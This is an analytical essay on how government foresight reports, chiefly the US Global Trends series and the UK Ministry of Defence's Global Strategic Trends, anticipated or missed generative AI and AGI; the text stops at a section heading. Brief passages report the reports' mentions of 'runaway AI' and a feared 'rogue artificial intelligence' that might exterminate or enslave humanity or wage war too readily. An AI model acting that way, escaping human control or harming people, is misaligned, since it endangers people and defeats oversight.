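# How government foresight reports anticipated or missed generative AI and AGI

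## Foresight reports, wild cards and the arrival of large language models

A foresight report is a published government or intergovernmental study of how the next ten to thirty years might unfold, intended to inform policy rather than to predict. Intelligence agencies, defence ministries, science offices and international bodies such as NATO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) produce them, and by the late 2010s artificial intelligence was a standard topic. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. Such a model is a neural network that is trained to predict text and can then write, answer questions and program. ChatGPT was many people's first encounter with generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. It also led people to take more seriously the older idea of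 artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Whether foresight reports had prepared governments for these developments depends partly on what the reports were trying to do.

### Who writes foresight reports and who reads them

In *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world*, the School of International Futures (2021), a consultancy working for the British government, compared foresight in eight governments, including Canada, Finland, Singapore and the United States. All but the United States had a central foresight unit. Individual departments often had their own foresight staff too, most frequently in defence and in science and technology. The School wrote that ordinary planners extrapolate from the present, whereas foresight teams start from possible futures and ask what each would mean for decisions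 today.

Most readers of foresight reports are ministers, senior officials and the people who draft strategies for them. America's National Intelligence Council, which serves the head of US intelligence, has timed its Global Trends series to reach policymakers early in each presidential term. The School of International Futures found little evidence about the effects of foresight, and its interviewees valued the work but found it hard to trace a policy change to a particular study. Many foresight exercises had flagged pandemics as a major risk before Covid-19, but governments still failed to act on the warning or keep their attention on it. An accurate report on AI could also fail to influence policy.

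### Trends, scenarios, scans, surveys and rankings

Foresight documents make quite different kinds of claims. A trend report projects visible patterns into the future. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* begins this way, with demographics, environment, economics and technology, which it groups together as "structural forces" that are somewhat knowable from existing data. Technology is less predictable than this grouping suggests. Most of the adults of 2040 had already been born when the report was written, which gives a population forecast a firm starting point, but there is no comparable basis for forecasting the abilities of a machine that nobody has built.

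Scenarios are coherent accounts of possible futures, usually without probabilities. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes a common method for writing them. A team picks two "critical uncertainties", questions that matter a great deal and could go either way, crosses them to make a grid of four boxes, and writes a story for each box. If neither uncertainty concerns AI, AI can appear only as background detail. The toolkit also offers four stock storylines from the futurist Jim Dator. One of them is "transformation", in which a new technology or some other shock brings fundamental change. A set of scenarios based on these storylines will therefore include a breakthrough, but the method doesn't specify which one.

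Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter to policy. Each scanner writes one-page notes on new developments, so ten people writing one a week produce sixty in six weeks. The team then sorts the notes into themes and places them on a grid of likelihood against impact. GO-Science tells scanners to err on the side of including things that look irrelevant. This is sensible advice, but it means that a passing mention of a technology in a scan deserves less credit than a page on it in a more selective report.

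In a Delphi survey, experts answer over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing the group's. GO-Science's version uses a panel of about 12 to 16 people who stay anonymous to one another. Each person suggests around ten issues in the first round, picks the ten most important from the pooled list in the next, and scores the remaining issues in the last. Panels can be much larger. The UK's Food Standards Agency invited 300 participants to a Delphi survey on the food system. Some technology surveys also ask what year a development will arrive, which makes them unusually easy to check afterwards.

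Lists and rankings of disruptions start from events that would upset current plans. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy*, for example, contains 25 possible disruptions for 2030 to 2050. When compilers also rank their entries by likelihood, impact or timing, readers can see what they thought mattered most and where they ranked AI.

The boundaries between foresight methods are loose. OECD OPSI's methods guide, *Futures and foresight*, classes the Delphi survey as a technique within horizon scanning, while GO-Science treats the two as separate tools. *Global Trends 2040* moves from trends to five scenarios.

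### Wild cards, weak signals and discontinuities

A wild card is an event judged unlikely beforehand that would arrive suddenly and have large effects. People who write about the future often overlook the suddenness. Cars transformed cities when they replaced horses, but the change took decades and was visible to everyone, so calling it a wild card would excuse people who failed to notice it.

How unlikely an event seems also depends on who is judging. Maria Langan Riekhof and Herb Lin (2026) give an example from AI in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones. The release shocked policymakers in Washington, who had assumed that China could not do this, but not most AI researchers, who had been reading the Chinese papers. Langan Riekhof directed the group responsible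 for *Global Trends 2040*. She and Lin blame the surprise on too little regular contact between officials and researchers, and on a failure to imagine that Chinese engineers might find a way around their shortage of advanced chips.

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a change that may later become large. GO-Science adds that people think such signs significant "intuitively", which amounts to admitting that no test exists at the time. Langan Riekhof and Lin similarly argue that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give plenty of early warning about technology, but that it is hard to pick out the few developments that will matter.

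A discontinuity is a development that breaks a trend. It may take years or happen abruptly, and an abrupt one can also be a wild card. *Global Discontinuity*, a critique of scenario practice, attributes the neglect of such breaks to several factors, including gradualist theories of change, scientific reticence, a preference for whatever can be modelled with numbers, and closeness to policymaking. The last of these applies to nearly every government report.

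Langan Riekhof and Lin separate surprise at the emergence of a technology from surprise at its timing, uses, spread and later effects. Much of the argument about language models concerns two broader kinds of surprise: capability surprise, at what a technology can do, and adoption surprise, at how fast and how widely people take it up. An official who had read about a language model in 2020 could have been unsurprised by what ChatGPT could do and still have been astonished by the public demand for it.

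### What was visible, and when

A fair assessment of a foresight report considers what could have been known at the date of its latest evidence, which can be a year or more before publication. This lag matters a great deal because AI developed so quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the neural-network design on which the later GPT models rest. |
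| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). It writes passable paragraphs and attempts translation and summary without specific training for either. OpenAI withholds the full model until November, citing possible misuse. |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers and a colleague publish the scaling-law paper, which shows language models improving in a regular way as their size, training data and computing power grow. |
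| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It can attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public, free of charge. |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, which passes a simulated bar exam. |

By December 2026, AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. More than a billion people use AI.

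Everything in the table before November 2022 was public. Authors who stopped gathering evidence in 2018 could have known about the transformer but could not have named GPT-2, so the fair test is whether they allowed for something like it. Those still gathering evidence in late 2020 could in principle have drawn on GPT-3 and the scaling-law paper. Reports written after ChatGPT are better judged by their forecasts of what would come next, because naming language models had become easy by then.

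### Judging authors who decline to predict

Almost every foresight team says it does not predict the future. The National Intelligence Council writes that its goal is "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040". The OECD calls its 25 disruptions hypothetical, and the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* gives British civil service analysts the same message. GO-Science's reason is that forecasting models project past trends and assume that the system keeps working the same way, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes. Foresight is supposed to account for such change, and GO-Science pictures it as a cone of plausible futures that widens with distance from the present.

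Forecasters have reason to be modest. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in a CIA journal, reports that human predictions are on average not much better than chance or a simple actuarial model. *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, quotes forecasting scholars Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock as saying that most experts barely beat chance when predicting five years ahead, and that Global Trends looks fifteen to twenty years ahead.

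Even so, the disclaimer does not settle much, because hardly anyone respects it. Horowitz and Tetlock treated the Global Trends reports as predictions and checked them. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) did the same with the 2004 edition and found it "eerily prescient in some ways, and totally off in others". In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) complain that policymakers use fictional scenarios to make predictions about AI, whatever a scenario's proper purpose. The Council itself says in its introduction to *Global Trends 2040* that earlier editions "forecasted the potential for new diseases", and it is hard to see how it can claim its successes as forecasts without also counting its failures.

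Vague wording makes foresight reports harder to judge. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* points out that only clear forecasts can be measured for accuracy. A sentence such as "AI could reshape employment" cannot turn out false, and it doesn't help an employment minister decide what to do. A reasonable standard is therefore whether a reader who took the report seriously would have been better prepared for what came. That standard is fair to scenario writers, who need only have included the possibility in one of their scenarios, and it still lets a Delphi answer that gives a date count as right or wrong.

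By this standard, a report gets no credit for merely mentioning "AI". In 2018 the term covered face recognition, driverless lorries, targeting software and film recommendations, and a ministry could have prepared for all four without considering a machine that writes essays. "Terrorism" was a similarly broad category in 2000. *Global Trends 2015*, which the Council released less than a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, predicted that terrorists would keep attacking American military and diplomatic sites abroad, but it mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor an attack on American soil (Washington Times, 2012). Horowitz told the newspaper that the growing threat from non-state groups had been a clear trend and that the report lacked imagination.

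Five questions get past the label, and they apply to every type of report:

1. Did the authors name language models or generative AI? The exact term matters less than the idea, since few people said "generative AI" before 2022. A passage on software that writes convincing prose is enough.
2. Did they expect one system to do many tasks? Most AI in use during the 2010s did a single job. ChatGPT could draft a letter, explain a contract and correct a program, and this breadth is what exposed so many occupations at once.
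3. Did they give a date or a rate? Without one, a reader cannot tell whether to act this year or in 2035.
4. Did they foresee the consequences that followed, such as machine-written schoolwork, cheap disinformation or pressure on office jobs? Authors can get these right while being wrong about the technology behind them, and they deserve credit for it.
5. How did they treat AGI? They might leave it out, put it beyond their horizon, give it a scenario or plan for it, and their definitions differ as well.

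Hindsight can distort judgments of foresight reports in two opposite ways. First, people who know how a story ended tend to overrate how predictable it was. In February 2019 GPT-2 was one of a great many AI announcements, most of which led to little, but it now looks like a warning that only a careless official could have missed. Second, hindsight can make a report seem more prescient than it was. The edition that Defense One reread runs to 119 pages, and some sentence in a document that long will fit almost any outcome. A useful check is whether the sentence would have fitted equally well if driverless lorries had arrived and chatbots had not. If so, it does not count as anticipating language models.

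Any verdict on these reports also depends on when it is made. Many of the reports look to 2040 or beyond, and a passage on AGI that seemed extravagant in 2021, or prudent in 2023, may look different after the progress of 2026.

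## The United States: Global Trends from 1997 to its end in 2025

Global Trends was the US government's main public foresight series. The National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the American intelligence agencies, published the first edition in 1997 and six more by 2021. The Council's parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists the editions by target year: 2010, 2015, 2020, 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. A new edition came out roughly every four years, and the period covered grew from 13 years in the first to 19 in the last.

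The last two editions are the most useful for judging what American intelligence analysts expected of AI. The first came out in January 2017, five months before Google researchers published the transformer, and the second is dated March 2021, ten months after OpenAI described GPT-3.

### How the Council made the reports

The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group led the work on the 2021 edition, which took three years of research, according to its acknowledgements. Officials from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the departments of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury attended workshops, reviewed drafts and wrote some of the background papers. The State Department's intelligence bureau hosted dozens of meetings with outside experts. Think tanks including RAND, Brookings and Britain's Royal Institute of International Affairs supplied commissioned studies.

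The team also exchanged ideas with foresight offices in Britain, Canada, Finland, Singapore and Sweden, and at the European Union and the OECD. Several of these offices publish their own long-range reports. If those reports agree with Global Trends about AI, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from teams that had not exchanged ideas.

Most of the academic advice came from scholars of international relations. One of them, John Ikenberry of Princeton, led workshops with the group that included more than thirty other scholars, most from the same field. But the Council also had access to people who followed AI closely. Jason Matheny, who reviewed early material, had run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research-funding body, and then founded a centre at Georgetown University that studies AI and security. James Manyika, then studying automation at the consultancy McKinsey, was among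 those who wrote papers, organised workshops or gave talks. None of the organisations the Council thanked by name was an AI laboratory.

### AI in the 2017 edition

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* (2017) was published before the first GPT model, but its forecast for employment came fairly close. It warned that automation and AI threatened jobs "up and down the socioeconomic ladder", including "even white-collar services". The word "even" suggests that the Council expected this to surprise readers.

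The forecast was less accurate about how automation would happen. It predicted that developers would learn to break more jobs into parts and automate those parts. That is a good description of office software in the 2010s, when a company might buy one program to read invoices and another to schedule deliveries. ChatGPT spread differently because a single system could attempt many of the parts without anyone first breaking down the job.

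*Paradox of Progress* did trace the effect of job losses on public finances. If machines replace workers and hold down wages, income tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy, or even shrink, and governments that depend on them may have to turn to value-added taxes. A finance ministry could have used that argument in 2017, whichever technology ended up replacing workers.

The National Intelligence Council wrote that AI without regulatory standards was likely to be dangerous to people "even if less capable than human intellect". This qualification is useful because it means that governments shouldn't wait for human-level machines before writing rules. The council also expected international institutions to fall behind on AI, as on genome editing, because technology would change faster than states could agree on standards. It called existential risks from AI, synthetic biology and genome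 editing "real", but did not explain at that point how AI might cause a catastrophe.

### The AI chart of 2021

The technology chapter of *Global Trends 2040* covers AI, biotechnology, new materials and manufacturing, and connected devices. The National Intelligence Council chose these fields after consulting technology leaders. The AI section is about two pages long, and a chart of AI's past and future takes up much of the first page.

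The chart plots machine intelligence against time, from 1970 to 2060. Its examples of narrow AI, labelled as systems that perform one specific task, are aeroplane autopilots, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. The only other category is AGI, which would match or exceed human capability and intelligence. A note beside it reads "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

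The chart has only two categories, and GPT-3 belonged between them. It could attempt translation, answer questions, write prose and produce simple computer code, so it was far broader than a spam filter, but it was well short of a person at most of these things. Someone who had learned about AI from the chart would have been watching for better single-purpose machines, with driverless cars next, or for a machine equal to a human being. They would have had no reason to watch for a machine that did many things imperfectly. Only one of the six examples, the spam filter, deals with written text, and it sorts messages rather than writing them.

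The division between narrow and general AI was conventional at the time, and admitting that the arrival of AGI was unclear was more honest than inventing a date. But the report could also have described what a partly general system would look like, or which results would suggest that AGI was getting closer. Officials could then have checked for those signs each year.

### Language models and the question of timing

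The technology chapter does not mention language models, GPT-3 or software that writes text. The closest it comes to the technology behind ChatGPT is some remarks on fake video.

Production lag does not adequately explain why *Global Trends 2040* omits GPT-3. The chapter praises the rapid development of effective Covid-19 vaccines, and the first trial results showing that the vaccines worked came in November 2020, about six months after OpenAI described GPT-3. The report was publicly released on 8 April 2021, according to *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* in World Politics Review. The team may have added the vaccine passage without revising the pages on AI, but it had time to include GPT-3 if it had thought the model important.

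The Global Trends reports described the causes of AI progress more accurately than its results. The National Intelligence Council attributed the growth of AI to simultaneous increases in good data, computing power and fast communication links. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had described three ingredients of scaling in 2020: data, computing power and model size. The council's explanation included the first two but left out model size.

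Under the heading "Data Will Be King", Global Trends argued that organisations already collecting, classifying and selling data would have the advantage, because industries that relied on AI would need huge quantities of it. This was reasonable advice for a firm training a system on its own customer records, but less helpful for language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on text from the public web, and a person using ChatGPT does not need to supply any training data.

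Global Trends 2040 also did not say when or how fast AI would advance, beyond stating that by 2040 it would benefit almost every aspect of life. The same chapter gave figures for other technologies. It cited an estimate that connected devices would increase from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025, and suggested that biotechnology could affect 20 per cent of global economic activity by 2040. A table listed ten applications of biotechnology, with the benefits and risks of each. The chapter gave no comparable figures for AI, and a reader could not tell whether to expect major changes in two years or in nineteen.

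The chapter does contain a general warning that the time needed to develop and deploy a technology was falling from decades to years, and sometimes further, and that one company or country might exploit an invention before its rivals had started. This describes late 2022 rather well, but it would have fit the sudden success of a new battery or gene therapy equally well. It therefore prepared readers for technological surprises in general more than for generative AI.

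### What the 2021 edition got right

Global Trends 2040 was much more accurate about AI's consequences. Its AI section, headed "Artificial Intelligence Becoming Mainstream", forecast that AI would reach health care, transport, education, farming and everyday software. The direction was right, but the target year was 2040 and AI was in mass use by 2026, so an official who fully accepted the forecast could still have been surprised by how soon AI was adopted.

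The clearest success of the Global Trends reports was on synthetic media. Global Trends 2040, published in 2021, warned that fabricated media produced in real time could distort people's sense of reality on a far greater scale than existing disinformation. It predicted that companies and other organisations would use deepfakes, or convincingly faked video, for marketing and to push political stories. Deepfakes are a form of generative AI, so the report deserves credit, but they were already familiar by then, and the prediction extended a visible trend in video. The report did not consider that written text, which is cheaper to produce and easier to tailor to each reader, might also be fabricated this way.

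The technology chapter of *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, was right about jobs but vaguer than the 2017 report. It predicted that AI would transform nearly all industries, create some kinds of work and eliminate others, and that many people would work in teams with machines. The last prediction fairly describes how programmers and office workers came to use language models. The chapter's specific examples of disruption, though, were in manufacturing and supply chains. It contained nothing like the 2017 warning about white-collar services, even though the evidence for that warning had become stronger. It also predicted personalised education but not machine-written homework.

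Global Trends 2040 also said that large technology firms increasingly had resources and influence to rival those of some states, and that their interest in expanding sales could conflict with a government's interest in controlling a technology. A company, OpenAI, later decided when the public would get ChatGPT. The report expected adoption to run ahead of regulation and ethical debate, which would leave lasting anxiety and political division. The 2017 edition makes a similar point about standards, so this was a consistent view within the Council.

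### AGI and "runaway AI"

*Global Trends 2040* only defines AGI and plots it on a chart. The main text describes it as a future system that may match or exceed a human's capacity for understanding and learning, while the chart's caption mentions only matching it. Neither passage discusses how such a system would affect the economy, the balance of power or human control, and the rest of the AI section covers applications that don't require AGI.

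Several pages later, in a paragraph on existential risks, the National Intelligence Council lists "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It describes them all as "low-probability, high-impact events", known in foresight as wild cards. It says they are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but that identifying them early and planning for them can still help. The Council does not connect runaway AI to its chart, which gives the timing of AGI as unknown. It is not obvious how the Council could call runaway AI improbable without a view on when AGI might appear or what it could do. The wording is a little milder than in 2017, when the Council called the existential risk from AI real.

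### Five scenarios, none about AI

AI appears only in the background of the five scenarios that end *Global Trends 2040*. The scenarios could have included a breakthrough in AI even if the trend chapters had missed it, but the questions they started from made this unlikely. ODNI's *Scenarios for 2040*, the web version, explains that there were three, none of them about technology: how severe global challenges become, how states and other groups deal with the world, and what states prioritise.

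AI plays its largest part in "Renaissance of Democracies", the most optimistic of the five scenarios. In ODNI's account, the success of Covid-19 vaccines leads democratic countries to cooperate on research into AI, biotechnology and other fields. A decade of breakthroughs follows, then an economic boom and a recovery of public trust. By the mid-2030s the United States and its allies lead the world in AI, robotics and several other technologies, while repression has driven scientists out of China and Russia. New tools help people to spot false information. AI is one of several causes of the boom, and the scenario would hardly change if biotechnology had produced all the growth.

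In "Separate Silos", the world has split into rival economic blocs. ODNI mentions AI only once in this scenario, as one of several technologies, along with new energy technologies and 3D printing, that help some countries manage with less trade. Innovation as a whole declines because researchers can no longer work across borders.

AI is absent from "A World Adrift", in which China gains influence while the richer democracies stagnate and, as ODNI puts it, "technology fails to provide solutions". It is also absent from "Competitive Coexistence", in which the United States and China compete for technological dominance while trading with each other, but the technologies described are for surveillance, clean energy and carbon capture. The fifth scenario, "Tragedy and Mobilization", is about a food catastrophe that ODNI attributes to climate events and environmental damage.

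*Global Trends 2040* includes two scenarios meant to show radical change, and both begin with a severe discontinuity. "Separate Silos" starts with the collapse of globalisation, and "Tragedy and Mobilization" starts with an environmental disaster. The report has no equivalent scenario for technology, in which a machine that can do much of the world's office work arrives within a few years and governments have to respond. One such scenario would have been enough to earn the report credit.

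### How the series ended

The next edition, due in 2025, would have been the first since the release of ChatGPT, but it never came out. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, President Trump's Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that would cut her office by nearly half. She abolished the Strategic Futures Group and rejected the edition it had drafted.

ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation says the group was closed because it had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for" and pushed a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and concluded that it broke "professional analytic tradecraft standards", the rules that intelligence analysts follow on evidence and objectivity, to promote an agenda contrary to all of the president's national security priorities. The document does not identify the standards or quote any passage that broke them. It gives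 no savings figure for closing the group, although it gives figures for several other offices, such as $40 million a year from merging the intelligence agencies' university into another one.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. He said the country could be left unprepared for threats such as climate change, and called the attack on the staff's professionalism "offensive and wrong". Other former officials told *The New York Times* that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels.

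Outsiders cannot check the complaint about tradecraft without seeing the draft. The complaint about priorities is weaker on its face. A study of the next twenty years is supposed to cover dangers the government of the day isn't concentrating on, so a conflict with the president's priorities does not by itself show that the analysis was bad. The criticism would be fair if the authors had selected their evidence to create the conflict, but the fact sheet contains no example of this.

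Neither the fact sheet nor the critics' published replies mention anything in the draft about AI. The dispute was about politics and climate, but the Council's first long-range view of AI after ChatGPT was lost with the rest of the draft. Straight Arrow News noted that reviving the series would be difficult, since a new administration would have to assemble a team and gather much material before publishing anything. According to the ODNI fact sheet, Gabbard also told IARPA, the research-funding body that Matheny once ran, to concentrate on near-term problems instead of long-term ideas that might never prove relevant.

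### AI in the annual threat assessments

The intelligence agencies continued to publish their Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires. Unlike Global Trends, it mainly covers threats to the United States over the next year, so the agencies had little reason to discuss the 2030s in it. It has almost no production lag because they can update it until just before release. The 2026 edition came out in March and used information available up to the 14th.

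ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) discusses generative AI mainly as part of the threat from China. The agencies were almost certain that China had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and they described a boom in Chinese generative models. They judged that China's armed forces probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people online and support attack networks. The Council had warned about synthetic media in 2021, and within four years the agencies were routinely reporting its use. In 2024, they said, pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments among Americans over immigration, abortion and drugs.

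A year later, AI had its own section, next to quantum computing. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called it "a defining technology for the 21st century" and explained that generative models could produce long-form text, images, video and audio. It reported that armed forces had already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and said that people must keep control of the machines. The agencies had earlier emphasized data as the driver of progress ("Data Will Be King"), but they now stressed advanced chips, which let developers train the largest and most expensive models on massive datasets at speeds that might otherwise be impossible. This comes close to describing scaling, which the scaling-law paper had set out about six years earlier.

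The same document's AI section says the technology could influence both attack and defence in cyber operations, but its section on cyber threats, which covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs, does not mention AI.

The 2026 section on AI does not mention AGI either. The one-year horizon does not fully explain the omission, because the section on quantum computing discusses a machine that no country has built, one powerful enough to break the encryption that protects banking and government records. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls the timetable for quantum computing unclear, but still describes what such a machine would endanger and why work on stronger encryption has become more pressing. It could have written a similar paragraph about AGI without predicting when AGI would arrive.

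## The United Kingdom's Global Strategic Trends of 2018 and 2024

Britain's closest equivalent to the American series is the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*. The ministry's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, has produced seven editions since 2003, mainly for people who plan strategy, policy and equipment. The sixth was published in October 2018 and looks ahead to 2050, while the seventh was published in September 2024 and looks ahead to 2055. Unlike the American series, *Global Strategic Trends* has an edition published after ChatGPT's release, so readers can compare the same office's views on AI before and after it.

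The seventh edition's timing was partly luck. The ministry updates the series every four years, according to a government blog post, *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018). On that schedule, it would have appeared in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT.

### Seventy research papers and one chart

The centre's Futures Team began work on the 2018 edition early in 2016, with a review of past editions, an online survey and a search for the future-related subjects that had attracted the most publications since 2014. Workshop participants then chose 39 topics, and the team added three. A team member researched each topic, and the centre commissioned more than 70 pieces of academic research from 42 institutions. Only one paper in the Ministry of Defence's bibliography has artificial intelligence in its title, a 2017 study of its strategic implications by Kenneth Payne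 of King's College London. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, contributed nine papers on climate. These titles suggest which subjects the team explored in depth, but only roughly, because papers on automation and the future of work also bear on AI.

The team declined to give probabilities for its findings, arguing that such figures would be "simplistic, and probably misleading". It used "likely", "probably" and "almost certainly" on nearly every page but did not define them, so a planner could not tell whether "likely" meant 55 per cent or 90 per cent.

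The 2018 edition charts 16 "focus areas" where the team saw a high potential for profound change, rather than giving probabilities. The chart plots each area by the size and uncertainty of its impact, based partly on a crowd-sourced survey, and larger bubbles mark areas where assessments varied more. The ministry did not ignore AI, since "Harnessing artificial intelligence" appears alongside climate change, nuclear and other weapons of mass effect, and the erosion of state sovereignty. It is first in the chart's key, although the ministry does not present the numbering as a ranking.

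But a single bubble represented all of AI. A respondent thinking of targeting software would have scored the same item as one thinking of driverless lorries, and their scores could not show whether either expected AI that could write.

### Faces, Go and poker

The 2018 edition's main passage on AI is a single paragraph beside a map of economic gains. It gives three examples of recent progress: AI systems had outperformed people at identifying faces in images, beaten the world champion at Go, and defeated leading poker players over many games. The Ministry of Defence expected more practical uses to follow, such as finding the best delivery route or working out which shoppers might want a new product and be able to afford it. It wrote that AI could add almost $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with the largest share going to China.

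The ministry credited these advances to reinforcement learning, which it described as "modelled loosely on the neurons of human brains". That describes neural networks, which are a separate idea. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program tries different actions and receives a reward for those that work. A system can use both, as the one that won at Go did. The ministry's source for the Go result is a paper called *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*.

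This mistake could mislead a reader about where AI was heading. Reinforcement learning works best where there is a clear score, as in a game or a delivery schedule, so a reader who thought it drove progress would have looked for the next advances in tasks of that kind. Large language models instead learn by predicting ordinary text. Google researchers had published the transformer 16 months before the 2018 edition. That edition could not have named GPT-2, which arrived four months after it, but its account of AI leaves no place for such a model.

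Another passage, on work, comes closer by describing a sequence of three kinds of machine. With "assisted intelligence", a machine such as an autopilot helps a worker with a task. With "augmented intelligence", which the ministry expected in the coming decades, people and machines make decisions together. With "autonomous intelligence", machines think and act for themselves.

Many office workers came to use ChatGPT much as the middle stage describes, asking it for a draft or an opinion and then deciding what to keep. In this respect the British scheme was better than the National Intelligence Council's 2021 chart, which had nothing between a single-purpose machine and the equal of a human being. The British scheme's timing was too slow, since ChatGPT arrived after four years rather than decades. The scheme also measures how much people leave to the machine, not how many different things it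 can do.

"Many researchers", the ministry wrote, believe that the last stage, autonomous intelligence, will arrive by 2050. The footnote cites *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's popular book on the danger of advanced AI, which refers in its subtitle to "the end of the Human Era". The ministry used the date in a discussion of employment, and the only consequence it drew was that there would be less work that people were best placed to do.

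### If the trend continues

The Ministry of Defence also wrote that funding for AI start-ups had risen from $0.1 billion in 2009 to $1.2 billion in 2015, and that if the trend continued, they could secure hundreds of billions of dollars by 2050, or "perhaps trillions".

Funding had multiplied by twelve in six years. The sixth root of 12 is about 1.513, which means growth of roughly 51 per cent a year. Continuing at that rate from 2015 gives these figures:

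| Year | Annual funding at about 51 per cent growth |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 billion (the starting figure) |
| 2021 | $14.4 billion |
| 2024 | $50 billion |
| 2025 | $75 billion |
| 2026 | $114 billion |
| 2032 | $1.4 trillion |
| 2050 | $2,400 trillion |

On this trend, funding would pass $100 billion in 2026, 24 years before the ministry's date. By 2050 it would be many times the output of the world economy, which is impossible. The ministry's figure of $500 billion in 2050 implies much slower growth, of only about 19 per cent a year.

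The starting figure is so small that rounding it affects the projection. If "$0.1 billion" stood for anything from $50 million to $150 million, the growth rate was between 41 and 70 per cent, and the trend passes $100 billion between 2024 and 2028. If the ministry meant a running total rather than a yearly amount, the 51 per cent trend passes $100 billion in 2024.

Actual funding grew faster than the central trend. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up investment, counted more than $100 billion for AI-related companies in 2024. It probably included more kinds of company than the ministry's source, so the two series are not strictly comparable. That difference matters much less for a single deal, and in March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, about 33 times what the ministry had reported for the entire field in 2015.

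The team was right to doubt that anything could grow by 51 per cent a year for 35 years, but it made the mistake of giving the result only for 2050. Someone planning military equipment in 2018 needed to know about the next ten years, and by the ministry's own figures, AI companies might be raising sums on the scale of a large country's defence budget within that time.

The ministry made a similar mistake with computing power, which matters more for language models. It reported that a supercomputer built in 2017 could do 750,000 times as many calculations per second as one from 1993. If the trend continued, it wrote, the computers of 2050 could be "hundreds of thousands" of times more powerful than those of 2017. But the first rise took 24 years, so the same rate of growth would produce another 750,000-fold increase by 2041 and an increase of about 120 million times by 2050. The ministry did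 add that the physical limits of microchips might slow progress, which is a good reason to expect slower growth, but its estimate was for what could happen if the trend continued.

Like the American analysts, the team knew that data and computing power were driving AI. It wrote that greater processing power would "fuel developments in artificial intelligence", but it did not consider what a machine might be able to do if that power grew another hundredfold or thousandfold.

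### The singularity, in three words

Each thematic chapter of the 2018 edition ends with a list of possible discontinuities. The last of the ten in the economy chapter is "Development of singularity". The word usually refers to a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can predict, or perhaps control, what follows. The Ministry of Defence gave no definition, date or explanation. The item immediately follows "Automation-driven fiscal collapse" in a list that also includes a new reserve currency and the sudden closure of trade routes.

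The team deserves some credit for including it, since the National Intelligence Council's scenarios three years later had no comparable event. But officials could have done very little with a three-word mention. The same page lists "watch points", signs that part of an imagined future may be emerging. The most relevant are the number of jobs being automated and the growth of teamwork between people and machines. Neither would show whether machines were becoming able to do AI research, which someone worried about a singularity would want to know.

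The executive summary has a more useful entry, which gives "the proliferation of a disruptive technology, such as artificial intelligence or genomic editing" as an example of a discontinuity. Proliferation means spread, so the team had considered that AI might break a trend by reaching many people quickly, as well as by becoming more capable. This is close to what happened in late 2022, when generative AI was adopted surprisingly fast. But the phrase would have applied equally well to face recognition or cheap drones, and the team did not develop the idea.

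The chapter on conflict is bolder and describes a fear that, once people allow machines to kill, a "rogue artificial intelligence" might decide to exterminate or enslave humanity. The ministry attributed this fear to "some" people without saying whether it shared it. It doubted that every country would accept a ban on autonomous weapons, let alone enforce one. It also thought faster missiles might lead some states to hand their defences to an AI, and that others might let one command wider military operations. Such an AI might resort to violence too readily because it took no account of human suffering, but it might also prevent rash wars because it would have no ego or national pride.

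These pages have aged better than the paragraph on faces and poker. They include a forecast that AI would attack computer networks by constantly probing for weaknesses and inventing new methods at great speed. By 2026, that was a fair description of what AI agents could do in tests. The pages on international law are more tentative, discussing what would be needed "if" AI became advanced enough for use in warfare. Different researchers evidently wrote the two passages, and the editors did not reconcile them.

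### Four future worlds with much the same AI

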